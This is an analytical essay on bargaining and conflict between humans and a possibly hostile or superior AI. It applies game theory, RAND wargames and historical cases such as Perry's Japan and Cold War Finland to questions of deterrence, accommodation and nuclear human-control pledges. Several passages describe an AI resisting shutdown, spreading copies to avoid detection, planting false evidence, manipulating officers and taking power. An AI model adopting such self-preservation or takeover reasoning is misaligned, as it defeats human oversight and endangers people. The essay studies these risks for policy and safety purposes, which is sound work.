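The RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would be bound by the limits of computation and physics, so it would always need hardware and energy. People would therefore have something to threaten, but they might not be able to reach it. Having many copies would protect an AI in the same way that having many weapons protects a large nuclear arsenal, because an attacker would have to find every one. If the AI had 1,000 copies and people had a 99 per cent chance of finding each one independently,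 their chance of finding them all would be about 1 in 23,000.

An AI might not mind losing a copy, or even being switched off, if another system would keep pursuing its goals. But it might fear that people would replace it with a newer model that had different goals. It would then have a reason to want a halt to AI development, as many people do, and people could offer a halt when bargaining with it.

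A threat also has to depend on what the AI does. A government that plans to shut the AI down in any case has almost nothing left to threaten it with. Suppose an AI values staying switched on at 10, and expects people to shut it down with 80 per cent probability if it defies them and 70 per cent if it obeys. Obedience is then worth 3 and defiance 2, so the AI does better by defying them if that brings some other benefit worth more than 1. If people could credibly promise to cut the probability of shutdown to 10 per cent if it obeys, obedience would be worth 9.

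### Why a deal might fail

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, applies the bargaining theory of war to AI. Goldstein argues that the costs of fighting may not be enough to produce a deal here, even if both sides act rationally. The argument has five main premises:

1. Some AIs will have goals that conflict with ours, the ability to reason strategically, and roughly human-level power.
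2. They will be able to act together on a large enough scale to fight.
3. People and AIs will often disagree about who would win.
4. AI will grow more powerful so quickly that neither side can trust a deal to last.
5. If fighting starts, the two sides will have few shared limits to stop it from escalating.

Goldstein's case that AI and human goals would conflict relies partly on "instrumental convergence", the idea that more power and resources help with almost any goal. Critics reply that developers may succeed in giving AI human values. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this the "alignment survival story" and doubt it. Another objection is that wanting more resources doesn't usually lead to violence, since most people want more money but few rob banks. One commenter in the forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* answers that a single powerful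 agent with no concern for anyone else probably would try to take control, but finds it hard to predict what a less unified or less callous AI would do. The conflict Goldstein describes therefore seems likely only if training fails quite badly.

AIs might first act together by going on strike at companies that employ them, then by pooling money and forming mutual protection forces. Goldstein adds that they wouldn't need their own government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. But AIs from different developers might distrust one another as much as they distrust us. Goldstein would encourage this distrust by keeping AI designs varied, and cites Schelling's remark that a mob of twenty can't overpower a man with six bullets unless it can coordinate. A more capable system made up of identical copies would have less trouble coordinating.

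Disagreement about who would win can rule out every possible deal. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute. If both sides think the odds are even, each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4. If people put their own chance of winning at 90 per cent and the AI puts its own at 60, they expect 0.72 and 0.48. These add up to 1.2, so no split can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

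Goldstein gives several reasons to expect people and an AI to disagree about who would win a war. An AI's test scores don't show how likely it is to win, there have been no earlier wars between people and AI to learn from, and some weapons, such as poison gas, may not work on a computer. This uncertainty doesn't guarantee disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure. But they may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may treat their own victory as certain. A far more capable AI could perhaps correct them by demonstrating its power, though they might mistake the demonstration for an attack.

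A deal between people and an AI would be harder to trust than one between two states, because the two sides would be bargaining over things that themselves give power. People would want an off-switch and a limit on the AI's ability to improve itself. An AI that accepted an off-switch would become weaker at once and would have to rely on people not to use it. If people let the AI improve itself a little, it would be in a slightly stronger position in the next negotiation. Goldstein compares this to the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would give whoever held it an advantage in any later war.

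Goldstein accepts that two sides can keep striking new bargains if power shifts smoothly, so this premise depends on sudden jumps in capability. Rendall and colleagues also suggest that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. An AI might try to bind itself by opening its code to inspection, but people can't verify the reasoning of a superior system, so they couldn't tell whether the commitment was real. The AI would also have reason to doubt human promises, because a new government could cancel the last one's commitments.

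The missing limits concern what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places that two enemies can recognise without discussing them. Examples are a shoreline and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Focal points work best when both sides have the same thing to lose. A government that spares enemy cities hopes that the enemy will spare its own, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be in our cities.

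An AI trained on human writing may know these conventions very well, but that isn't enough if it would lose nothing by breaking them. Goldstein therefore suggests giving it something to lose. One proposal, adapted from a 1955 idea of Leo Szilard's, is to publish a "price list" that matches each human city to a computing cluster. Another is to grant AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. Both would give people a clear target for retaliation, but only if the AI couldn't copy itself elsewhere. A territory would also give the AI a place to build weapons.

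Each premise could fail, so they support the claim that war is a serious risk, but not that it is likely. Goldstein also limits the argument to AI of roughly human-level power. Goldstein writes that models of strategic conflict have no application to "humans who step on ant-hills", because conflict harms the stronger side less and less as the gap in power widens. The argument therefore applies mostly to the years before an AI becomes superior.

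### Why the approach may be the most dangerous time

A small game shows how the danger changes with the gap in power. Two sides must each choose to strike or hold without knowing what the other will do. The table shows what one side gets.

| | The other side holds | The other side strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 1 |

Goldstein uses a game with the same proportions for the choice between limited and total war. Both sides like peace best, with a payoff of 4. But if q is the probability that the other side will hold, holding is worth 4q and striking is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. Holding is better only if q is above 0.5, so two sides that both want peace can end up at war because each thinks the other will probably strike.

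Now suppose one side has become far superior. An attack barely hurts it, so it gets 3 when struck. The weak side gets only 0.5 by striking a strong side that holds, and nothing if both strike. The strong side's result comes first in each cell.

| | Weak side holds | Weak side strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Strong side holds** | 4, 4 | 3, 0.5 |
| **Strong side strikes** | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |

Whatever the weak side does, the strong side does better by holding (4 instead of 3, or 3 instead of 1). If the strong side holds, the weak side does much better by holding too. If the strong side attacks, the weak side gets nothing whether it holds or attacks, so neither side has any reason to strike first out of fear.

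Halfway between these two games, the strong side gets 1.5 when struck, and the weak side gets 1.75 if it alone strikes and 0.5 if both do. The strong side already has no motive to pre-empt. The weak side still has one, but only if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is above 82 per cent. Fear is therefore most dangerous when the two sides are close to equal, and an AI that starts out weaker than us has to pass through that stage to become stronger.

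The game also leaves out the future, and including it makes that stage worse. Suppose the sides are still equal and people are certain that the AI will hold today, but they think there is a probability r that it will take everything once it is superior. Holding is then worth 4(1 − r) to them and striking is worth 3, so they would do better to strike if r is above 25 per cent. This is the motive for preventive war, and reassurance about the AI's present intentions does not remove it.

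Peace under superiority also depends on an assumption about what the AI wants, because an AI that no longer has reason to attack out of fear may still attack for gain. So far, the AI gets 4 from cooperating and only 3 from attacking a side that holds. If taking what people have were worth 5 to it, it would attack a side that held, and the weak side would get nothing whether or not it fought back. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out the same condition in a game where people either trust an AI or pre-empt it, and a trusted AI cooperates if it expects less from confrontation than from peace.

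### Could legal rights make peace pay?

One way to change that calculation is to make peace worth more. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) expect that human-level AIs will by default pursue goals that people don't want, which puts AIs and people in strategic competition. The forum post *Beyond Control* explains this starting point as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. The game of equals becomes a prisoner's dilemma if attacking a side that holds is worth 5 instead of 3. Trust alone can't keep the peace there, because each side would attack even if it were sure that the other would not.

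Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts. An AI with those rights could earn money and buy computing time or electricity instead of seizing them. It would also lose its trading partners if it started a war. Goldstein draws here on an established hypothesis in political science that countries are less likely to fight if they trade with each other.

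Two sides that expect to deal with each other for a long time can cooperate even though each could gain this year by attacking. Suppose peace is worth 4 a year to each side, while a surprise attack brings the attacker 5 in the first year and 1 in each later year of war. Let w be the chance that there is another year after the present one. The expected total is 4/(1 − w) from peace and 5 + w/(1 − w) from an attack, so peace is better if w is above 0.25.

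This reasoning might not apply to a superior system. If it could win quickly and keep everything, attacking would bring it 5 every year, more than the 4 a year from trade, however long the trade lasted. Trade would then have to offer something it couldn't get more easily by force. People might have such things to offer while AI still depends on them to run power stations and chip factories, but probably fewer once robots can do that work.

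The proposal has another weakness, which follows from Goldstein's argument. An AI that earns money and buys computers becomes more powerful, so the deal meant to keep the peace also shifts power toward the AI. People could limit how much an AI may own, but a strict limit would make peace less valuable to it. The AI would also need to believe that courts would enforce its contracts against human defendants and that legislators would not repeal its rights in a panic. Rights therefore look most useful early, when people can still enforce both sides of the bargain and small, reversible deals can show whether each side keeps its word.

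Earlier writers mostly worried that an AI would carry out its assigned objective in a disastrous way nobody had foreseen. In *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, Totschnig (2025) argues that an AI might also come to fear people as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them. If each side could destroy the other, the effort to keep the AI under control might itself cause the war it was meant to prevent.

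Totschnig's remedy is much more radical than legal rights. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that humanity should surrender first if the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold. The AI would then have no reason to fear people, and in Totschnig's game both sides gain more from cooperation than from dominance.

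Whether the threshold is moderate depends on the alternative. In the game of equals, yielding is worth 4c, where c is the chance that the AI is cooperative. If the alternative is a war in which both sides strike, worth 1, people should yield when c is above 25 per cent. If they could instead get 3 by striking an AI that was holding, the threshold is 75 per cent. And if a hostile AI would exterminate people who had yielded, and they count that as −100 instead of 0, c would have to be above about 97 per cent for them to prefer yielding even to the war.

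Nobody can be that sure about a system whose reasoning people can't verify. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* also objects that a game with one turn each is too simple to model the relationship between people and AI. Totschnig's diagnosis seems stronger than the remedy. A government can take the danger of frightening an AI seriously, and avoid unconditional threats to destroy it, while keeping its own ability to resist.

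### How did officials respond in exercises?

The best available evidence of how a government might react comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. The players acted as members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to the president. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of whom had held senior posts. The other 33 were analysts, mostly from RAND. The fourth run was the only one in which all the players were officials.

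At the start, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

What the players wanted to do depended mainly on whom they blamed.

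| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat it as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible with China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. A wrong guess about who was responsible could lead two nuclear powers into a confrontation while the AI kept spreading. An AI that understood this would have good reason to leave false evidence. The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications, isolating data centres that might be infected and disabling dangerous robots.

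In every run, the players tried to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government knew which ones to switch off or could do it. Once they knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four also wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the public would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

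Nobody tried to strike a deal with the AI, but the AI never communicated in the scenario, which made a deal almost impossible. The exercise therefore can't show whether officials would accept an offer from an AI or think of making one. The players said they needed to better understand the AI's motives and psychology. The exercise does suggest that people who don't know what an AI wants will turn first to shutdown and attack, the reaction Totschnig fears.

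Four short games with many analysts and few serving leaders are weak evidence, and the designers deliberately made the players' government no better prepared than the one in office. RAND has been running more games, and Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played members of a Cabinet.

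### Would the available weapons work?

The players' uncertainty about how to counterattack was reasonable. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed a rogue AI that has spread around the world, threatens people on a catastrophic scale and can survive without human maintenance. The study did not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though Vermeer considered all of these probably critical to an overall strategy.

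| Measure | Intended effect on the AI | Main doubt | Cost to people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Damages its computers or power supply | Buildings may shield the computers | Ruined power grids and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | Stops it from spreading and coordinating | It may find other routes | Loss of payments, traffic control and public safety systems |
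| Counter-AI | Takes over its computing capacity or deletes it | The rogue AI may be more capable | A second AI that might escape control |

The electromagnetic pulse offers the least benefit for the harm it would do. In an extreme example, Vermeer estimates that it would take about 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse. Other nuclear powers might see the launches as the start of a first strike. The pulse could also hurt people more than the AI, because the AI might recover from backups while people struggled without electricity.

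An internet shutdown would be less destructive but hard to carry out. The internet has no central switch, and much of its equipment lies outside the United States. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt for the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer considers counter-AI more likely to work than the other two measures, though highly speculative. One type would multiply and use up the computing capacity that the rogue AI needs, and the other would find the rogue AI and delete it. A government could run its own system openly in large data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on machines it had broken into. But a counter-AI with enough freedom to win might be impossible to control, and tight controls might make it lose. Vermeer concludes that none of the three measures is likely to be reliable, which makes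 preventing a crisis especially important, and that governments should coordinate before one occurs.

They are also poor threats. A government that shut down the world's internet would do enormous harm to its own citizens, so an AI might reasonably doubt that it would do so over anything short of a catastrophe. A threat to cut the power to one data centre is much easier to believe. The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* recommends testing kill switches regularly so that everyone agrees that they work. The tests would make the threat more believable, but they could also give an AI that was already able to resist a reason to act before the next test.

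Players in RAND's exercises wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care so that the country could recover from an attack. Backups would also make a government's threat to switch systems off more credible, because it has much less to lose by disconnecting the internet if its hospitals and water systems can run for a month without it.

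## What would stability look like under a power that no one can check?

If the dangerous period of near-equality were over and a superior AI system, or a government that controlled one, could defeat any military on Earth, war might become rare. Weaker states would expect to lose, and the dominant power could get most of what it wanted without fighting. This peace could last a long time, but it would depend on the dominant power's goodwill, which nobody outside could verify.

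The power at the top could be a state, an AI or a company. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive lead could turn international relations from anarchy into a hierarchy, and that an AI beyond human control "might itself become the hierarch". The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) carries Andy Hall's warning that "AI dictatorship" could also mean rule by a company too powerful to regulate.

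Scholars disagree about whether a lopsided peace counts as stability. In 1964 the theorist Kenneth Waltz defined a stable system as one that lasts and adjusts peacefully, but he later dropped the second condition. A long and brutal occupation is stable under the later definition. Even crisis stability is easy to achieve if one side is helpless, since a state that is certain to lose gains nothing by striking first.

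### Does a wide gap in power prevent war?

Most modern theory about unmatched power concerns the United States after the Soviet collapse. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance would be both durable and peaceful. Great powers used to fight over which of them would lead, but no state could now hope to win that contest against the United States. The United States could also calm other countries' quarrels, because everyone knew which side would win once it intervened. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would disengage.

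This argument relies on everyone being able to see who would win. In 1999 a foreign government could count American aircraft carriers, but a government facing a far more capable AI might be unable to measure the AI's strength and could start a war by underestimating it. The argument also requires the dominant power to care about conflicts between others. An AI might ignore a war between two countries unless the war threatened its power supply.

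Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, accepts that a lone great power has no equal to fight, but points out that it can still fight weaker states. The United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 per cent. Great powers spent 18 per cent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, when there were several of them, and 16 per cent during the Cold War.

Monteiro also calculates that a great power's yearly chance of entering a new war was more than four times as high after 1990 as before 1946. That calculation divides the number of wars by the number of great powers. Without that division, there was one war every four years from 1816 to 1945 (33 wars), one every 15 years during the Cold War (three wars), and one every five or six years since 1990 (four wars). Wars were therefore more frequent under American dominance than during the Cold War but less frequent than before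 it, though four wars are too few to prove much.

In Monteiro's explanation of these wars, a weak state that distrusts the only great power cannot turn to another for protection. "We don't have a patron anymore," Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained after the Gulf War of 1991. The state's best protection is a nuclear weapon of its own, which the dominant power wants to stop it from getting. Fighting would probably end in defeat, but giving in would certainly leave the state exposed, so it may choose to fight. Other wars start when a weak state tests how much the dominant power will tolerate, as Iraq did by invading Kuwait.

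Countries with nuclear weapons can risk going along with the dominant power because they can deter it if it turns on them. If a superior system could disarm Russia and China, they would be in Iraq's position. Monteiro's theory also assumes that the dominant power's reach is limited. India and Pakistan fought in Kashmir in 1999 while the United States was occupied with Kosovo, although Pakistan had planned its operation years earlier. An AI that could run thousands of copies might always have the capacity to intervene.

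Monteiro writes that the theory stops applying once one power can control every other state's external behaviour, so it is a better guide to the years before that point, when weaker states may still hope to arm themselves in time.

### Why would the strong tie their own hands?

A dominant power might also keep the peace by limiting itself. Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines what the winners of major wars do with their new power. They can dominate the losers, go home, or build an order that others will accept. To build such an order, they have to convince weaker states that they will neither dominate nor abandon them. They do this by joining institutions that restrict their own freedom.

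After defeating Napoleon in 1815, the victors brought France into the Concert of Europe, an arrangement among the five major powers to keep the peace. The American Interest's *The Emerging Overbalance of Power* (2014) contrasts this with Napoleon's rule over Europe, which provoked resistance because other countries had not chosen it. Ikenberry's earlier article, *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, uses the binding effect of institutions to explain why American alliances outlived the Soviet threat. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises the work on restraint but doubts that institutions such as NATO bind strong states.

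States that won past wars had reasons to accept limits that an AI might lack. Occupying unwilling countries is expensive, and a state that expects its lead to shrink can benefit from fixing good terms early. Allies of the United States could also watch its government debate policy in public, and they could lobby its officials. A far more capable AI might not need willing partners, might expect its lead to grow, and might make decisions by reasoning that outsiders could not follow.

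Other constraints may be weak as well. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the limits international relations theory predicts for strong states generally do not apply to the United States. If they are right about a country that has voters and allies, an AI with neither would probably hold back only if its own goals gave it a reason to.

### Balance, join, hide or accommodate

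Weaker states have four broad ways to respond, with different consequences for their forces.

| Response | What the state does | Likely alert level | How it may fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | Arms itself or forms a coalition | High, with forces dispersed | The dominant power strikes before it is ready |
| Join | Puts its forces at the dominant power's service | Whatever the dominant power asks for | It cannot leave later |
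| Hide | Avoids attention and conceals a reserve | Low in public, higher in secret | Discovery looks like preparation for an attack |
| Accommodate | Accepts the dominant power's wishes abroad and keeps its own government | Low, with limited defences | The demands keep growing |

Monteiro distinguishes accommodating a stronger power from joining it, because a state can accept that power's preferences without actively trying to please it. Joining would appeal most to governments with little to lose. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI might send such governments its source code and promise to help them dominate the world. A coalition against the AI would then have trouble keeping its members.

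Most states would give in, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a state values full independence at 100, has a 5 per cent chance of keeping it by resisting, and would lose 30 in the fighting. Resisting is worth 0.05 × 100 − 30 = −25. Giving in leaves the state with a limited independence worth 40 if the dominant power honours its promise. If the chance of that is k, giving in is worth 40k. This is better than −25 even when k is zero, so a state that expects betrayal would still stand its forces down. Low alert levels everywhere would therefore not prove that any state trusted the dominant power.

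The state resists only if it finds the terms themselves intolerable, which in this example means valuing them below −25. In Monteiro's account, Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, because they could not accept their situation. A dominant power that wanted peace would have to leave weaker states something to lose.

### Japan and Perry's ships

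In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, two of them steamers. He delivered a letter from the president asking Japan to open its ports, and said he would return for the answer with a larger force. The shogunate, Japan's military government, had learned from Dutch traders how Britain defeated China in the First Opium War, and knew its coastal guns were far weaker than Perry's.

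The senior councillor, Abe Masahiro, asked the regional lords for advice. Many wanted to refuse the Americans but had no convincing plan for winning a war. The government began building gun batteries in the bay and lifted its ban on large ships. It told the lords to avoid provoking the Americans but to be ready to fight if attacked. Perry came back in February 1854, and in March Japan signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships needing supplies.

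Japan raised its readiness while ordering its forces to show restraint, which avoided a war it would have lost. But the concession led to others. Treaties signed in 1858 exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited Japan's control of its tariffs, and anger over them helped bring down the shogunate ten years later. Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911, after it had built a modern navy.

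Accommodation eventually worked for Japan because Japan could catch up. It could see what made Perry's ships superior, and several competing countries were willing to sell it the technology. A state facing a far more capable AI might not understand what had beaten it and might have no other supplier.

### Finland beside the Soviet Union

In September 1944, Finland signed an armistice that ended its second war with the Soviet Union. It gave up about a tenth of its territory, agreed to pay heavy reparations and leased Moscow a naval base at Porkkala, near Helsinki. Finnish officers hid weapons around the country in case of a Soviet occupation. The authorities found the caches in 1945, which embarrassed a government trying to reassure Moscow.

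In 1948 Finland signed a treaty with the Soviet Union, promising to resist any attack by Germany or its allies through Finnish territory, with Soviet help if necessary. It kept its parliament, its market economy and a small conscript army that could make an occupation costly. In return it gave up much of its freedom in foreign policy and some at home. Finland declined American aid under the Marshall Plan, and its politicians and newspapers avoided offending Moscow. In 1961 the Soviet Union demanded military consultations under the treaty. President Urho Kekkonen travelled to Siberia to talk Nikita Khrushchev out of them, and Kekkonen's main rival in the coming election withdrew.

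The Soviet Union returned its base at Porkkala to Finland in 1956, about four decades before the lease was due to end. Finns could check this restraint by walking around the empty base. The withdrawal did not prove that Soviet troops would never come back, but to return they would have had to cross a border that the Finnish army was watching.

Accommodation preserved more of Finland's independence than the difference in power would suggest. Finland had shown twice that conquering it would mean heavy losses, and a move against it might have pushed neutral Sweden towards NATO. The United States, which sent Perry to Japan, also had rivals in Asia. Neither Japan nor Finland faced a power that was unmatched everywhere, so these cases probably make accommodation look safer than it would be under a far more capable AI.

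### What could an AI offer as proof?

A superior system that meant to keep its promises might want people to know that. It could destroy some of its weapons or hand over a data centre, as Moscow handed Porkkala back to Finland. But people who watched it delete 1,000 copies of itself would not know whether another copy was running elsewhere.

The AI's strength also makes it harder for the AI to show honest intentions through concessions. A concession is good evidence of honesty only if a dishonest power would be unlikely to make it, and the further ahead the AI is, the fewer things a dishonest version would need to keep. Suppose people think there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI will keep its word. An honest AI would give up a certain weapon with 90 per cent probability, but a dishonest one would need the weapon and would give it up with only 10 per cent probability. If the AI gives it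 up, people's confidence rises to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03), or about 95 per cent. If a dishonest AI could easily manage without the weapon, it would give it up just as readily as an honest one, and confidence would stay at 70 per cent.

People might instead rely on the AI's own interests. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues that, under surprisingly weak conditions, a greedy superintelligence would not take everything. If several such systems competed, people could flee to whichever took least. A single system would limit what it took, as a rational autocrat would, because it would gain from a productive population. Economists call this an encompassing interest.

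Suppose people would produce 100 units a year if left alone, but produce 1 unit less for every percentage point of output that the AI takes. The AI gets the most by taking half. Output then falls to 50, of which the AI gets 25 and people keep 25. The AI limits what it takes out of self-interest, not benevolence, and would stop doing so if it could get more than 25 a year by using the same land and electricity for its own robots.

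Another approach is to build the restraint into the system. The forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that once artificial superintelligence (ASI) exists, democracy will survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI". It allows that an AI might refuse orders to violate people's liberties, and that people might trust it if its alignment were transparent. But to keep a future government or company from removing that commitment, the AI would have to resist changes to it, and then, as the post acknowledges, nobody could correct a mistake in its design.

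Developers have begun to write such commitments down. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a document in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The essay treats the document seriously but expresses doubt that corporate ethics can withstand financial pressure. People can test whether Claude refuses, but a more capable system might refuse only because it recognised the test.

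The older answer is to divide power. *The Enlightened Absolutists* cites the Greek historian Polybius, who thought Rome's constitution was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could check one another. The paper argues that constitutions work by attaching consequences to the abuse of power. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh place the control of superintelligence in this republican tradition. In earlier work, Deudney argues that people need protection both from violence where there is no government and from an unrestrained government.

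Dividing power works best when the parts are roughly equal. According to Rendall and colleagues, Deudney and Singh write that a superintelligence would have powers traditionally ascribed to gods, which suggests that a human senate could do little to check one. Several AIs might check one another instead, but a commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, objected that a conspiracy could manipulate a whole parliament of models. People would also have to trust the AIs to report any such conspiracy. Limiting a superior system's power therefore looks much more feasible before the system exists, while people can still decide how many systems to build and who controls them.

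### Standing down because the AI is convincing

A dominant power might not need to threaten anyone if it could persuade militaries to stand down. This possibility deserves attention because AI already out-argues champion debaters in text conversations. Rule by persuasion could be calmer than rule by force, since beaten armies tend to keep grudges and sometimes hidden weapons. But it would be harder to notice if something went wrong, because nobody would have issued an ultimatum and the officers most likely to object would have changed their minds.

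The political scientist David Lake argues that many relationships between states are hierarchies by consent. A dominant state provides protection and order, and weaker states accept its right to give certain commands. Lake finds that states under American authority spend less on their own defence, so low readiness can be a sign that they accept that authority. Fear can also produce low readiness, and the difference often shows when a country tries to leave. France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, and American troops left the country. Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, and the Soviet army overthrew its government.

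A military that stands down out of conviction looks more like France's allies than like Hungary, but the conviction matters only if people reached it in a way they could defend. Imagine three admirals whom an AI persuades to bring their submarines home:

- One sees evidence that a rival has dismantled its missiles, and her staff confirm it.
- One is frightened for his son, and the AI has built its messages around that fear.
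- One accepts a forecast that the patrols will cause a war. Nobody can check the forecast, but the AI's earlier ones were right.

The first admiral has exercised judgement, and the AI has manipulated the second. The third admiral's case is the hardest to assess and would probably be the most common under a superior system.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) examines several theories that bear on the third case. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People need not understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. The admiral can see that no war followed, but he cannot see whether the patrols would have caused one. John Rawls was stricter, requiring rulers to justify their power with reasons citizens can follow. David Estlund added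 that knowing better than other people does not in itself give anyone the right to rule them.

Rost tests a hypothetical superintelligence with limited governing authority against six requirements and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures by limiting what the AI may decide and helping government survive a breakdown. The other two, that people could not understand the AI's reasons and could never resist it, would need new political theory. Rost also finds that normally independent checks would weaken together because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the AI. For example, a court, a parliament and an auditor would not be independent checks if they all depended on the AI's own explanations.

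Most democracies accept that a central bank makes decisions few citizens understand. Their legislatures can hire other economists to review its work and can change its powers. Standing down on an AI's advice could be similarly legitimate if the military could get the advice checked and could return to its posts. If it could do neither, it would have given up self-government, even if the advice were excellent.

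### Would a benevolent master be so bad?

Some people would accept that loss in exchange for lasting peace. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if we were lucky, computers might keep us as pets. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that this would be a disaster however kindly they treated us. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in your choices in ways you don't control. On this view, a horse is not free even when its rider lets it wander. Citizens can be free under a government because they can overthrow it as a last resort, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence.

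Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument implies it would be bad for a perfectly good God to exist, which many people would reject. Luck imagines a future in which humanity has become decadent and fearful and plans to attack every alien civilisation that might become a threat. Luck thinks a friendly AI that could overrule us and stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against our wishes and would have to allow it. Luck concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop us for the right reasons. Parents have that kind of power over children, though Luck does not claim that adults need the same supervision.

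The example is close to the subject of preventive war. If two governments were about to start a nuclear war out of mutual fear, an AI that disabled their missiles would dominate them, but it would also save hundreds of millions of lives. It is hard to believe that the people it saved should wish it had respected their governments' freedom to fight. Luck's argument therefore seems to refute the claim that domination is always worse than the alternative.

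The argument gives much less support to handing over power in advance, because it depends on the AI interfering only for the right reasons, and Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"*, call the approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works and even more so if they don't. People would have to judge a superior system's reasons by its actions.

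A long peace could make governments careless about judging the AI's aims. Rendall and colleagues liken apparent success in AI alignment to nuclear deterrence, which governments have come to treat as permanent because it has not yet failed. After decades without a war, a government might scrap its last submarines and stop training crews to use them. If the AI's aims then turned out to differ from the government's, the government would have no forces left to put on alert.

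## Which rules and channels could keep forces restrained?

Governments can set rules for AI in their own headquarters, and agree on communication channels with their rivals, before a superior system exists. The rules they have announced so far mostly require a person to take part in nuclear decisions, which does little if that person cannot judge the AI's advice. Rules that don't rely on anyone outthinking the AI look more durable. For example, they could require forces to practise without it or check its claims against a radar it cannot access. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but its most important details were still undefined when their leaders met again in November.

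### What have the nuclear states promised?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association lists no such pledge from Israel or North Korea. Some pledges cover only the decision to use the weapons, while others also cover "informing" that decision, which means the warnings, intelligence and options that reach leaders.

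| State | Recent wording | Covers informing the decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, with France and the United States) | Yes |
| France | The same 2022 text, which it cited again in 2026 | Yes |
| Pakistan | Endorsed similar wording at an international summit (2024) | Yes |
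| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the United States), and over all relevant weapons systems (2025) | No |
| India | Decisions about nuclear weapons stay under human control (2026) | No |
| Russia | Human judgement plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field (2026) | Unclear |

Under the narrower wording, an AI could interpret the radar data, estimate the enemy's intentions and write the list of options, as long as a person made the final choice. The broader wording seems to rule that out, but its meaning depends on small differences in phrasing. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration's May 2026 version applies "in all cases" but no longer mentions every critical action, so having one official read a finished AI briefing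 might satisfy it. The difference may be only a matter of drafting.

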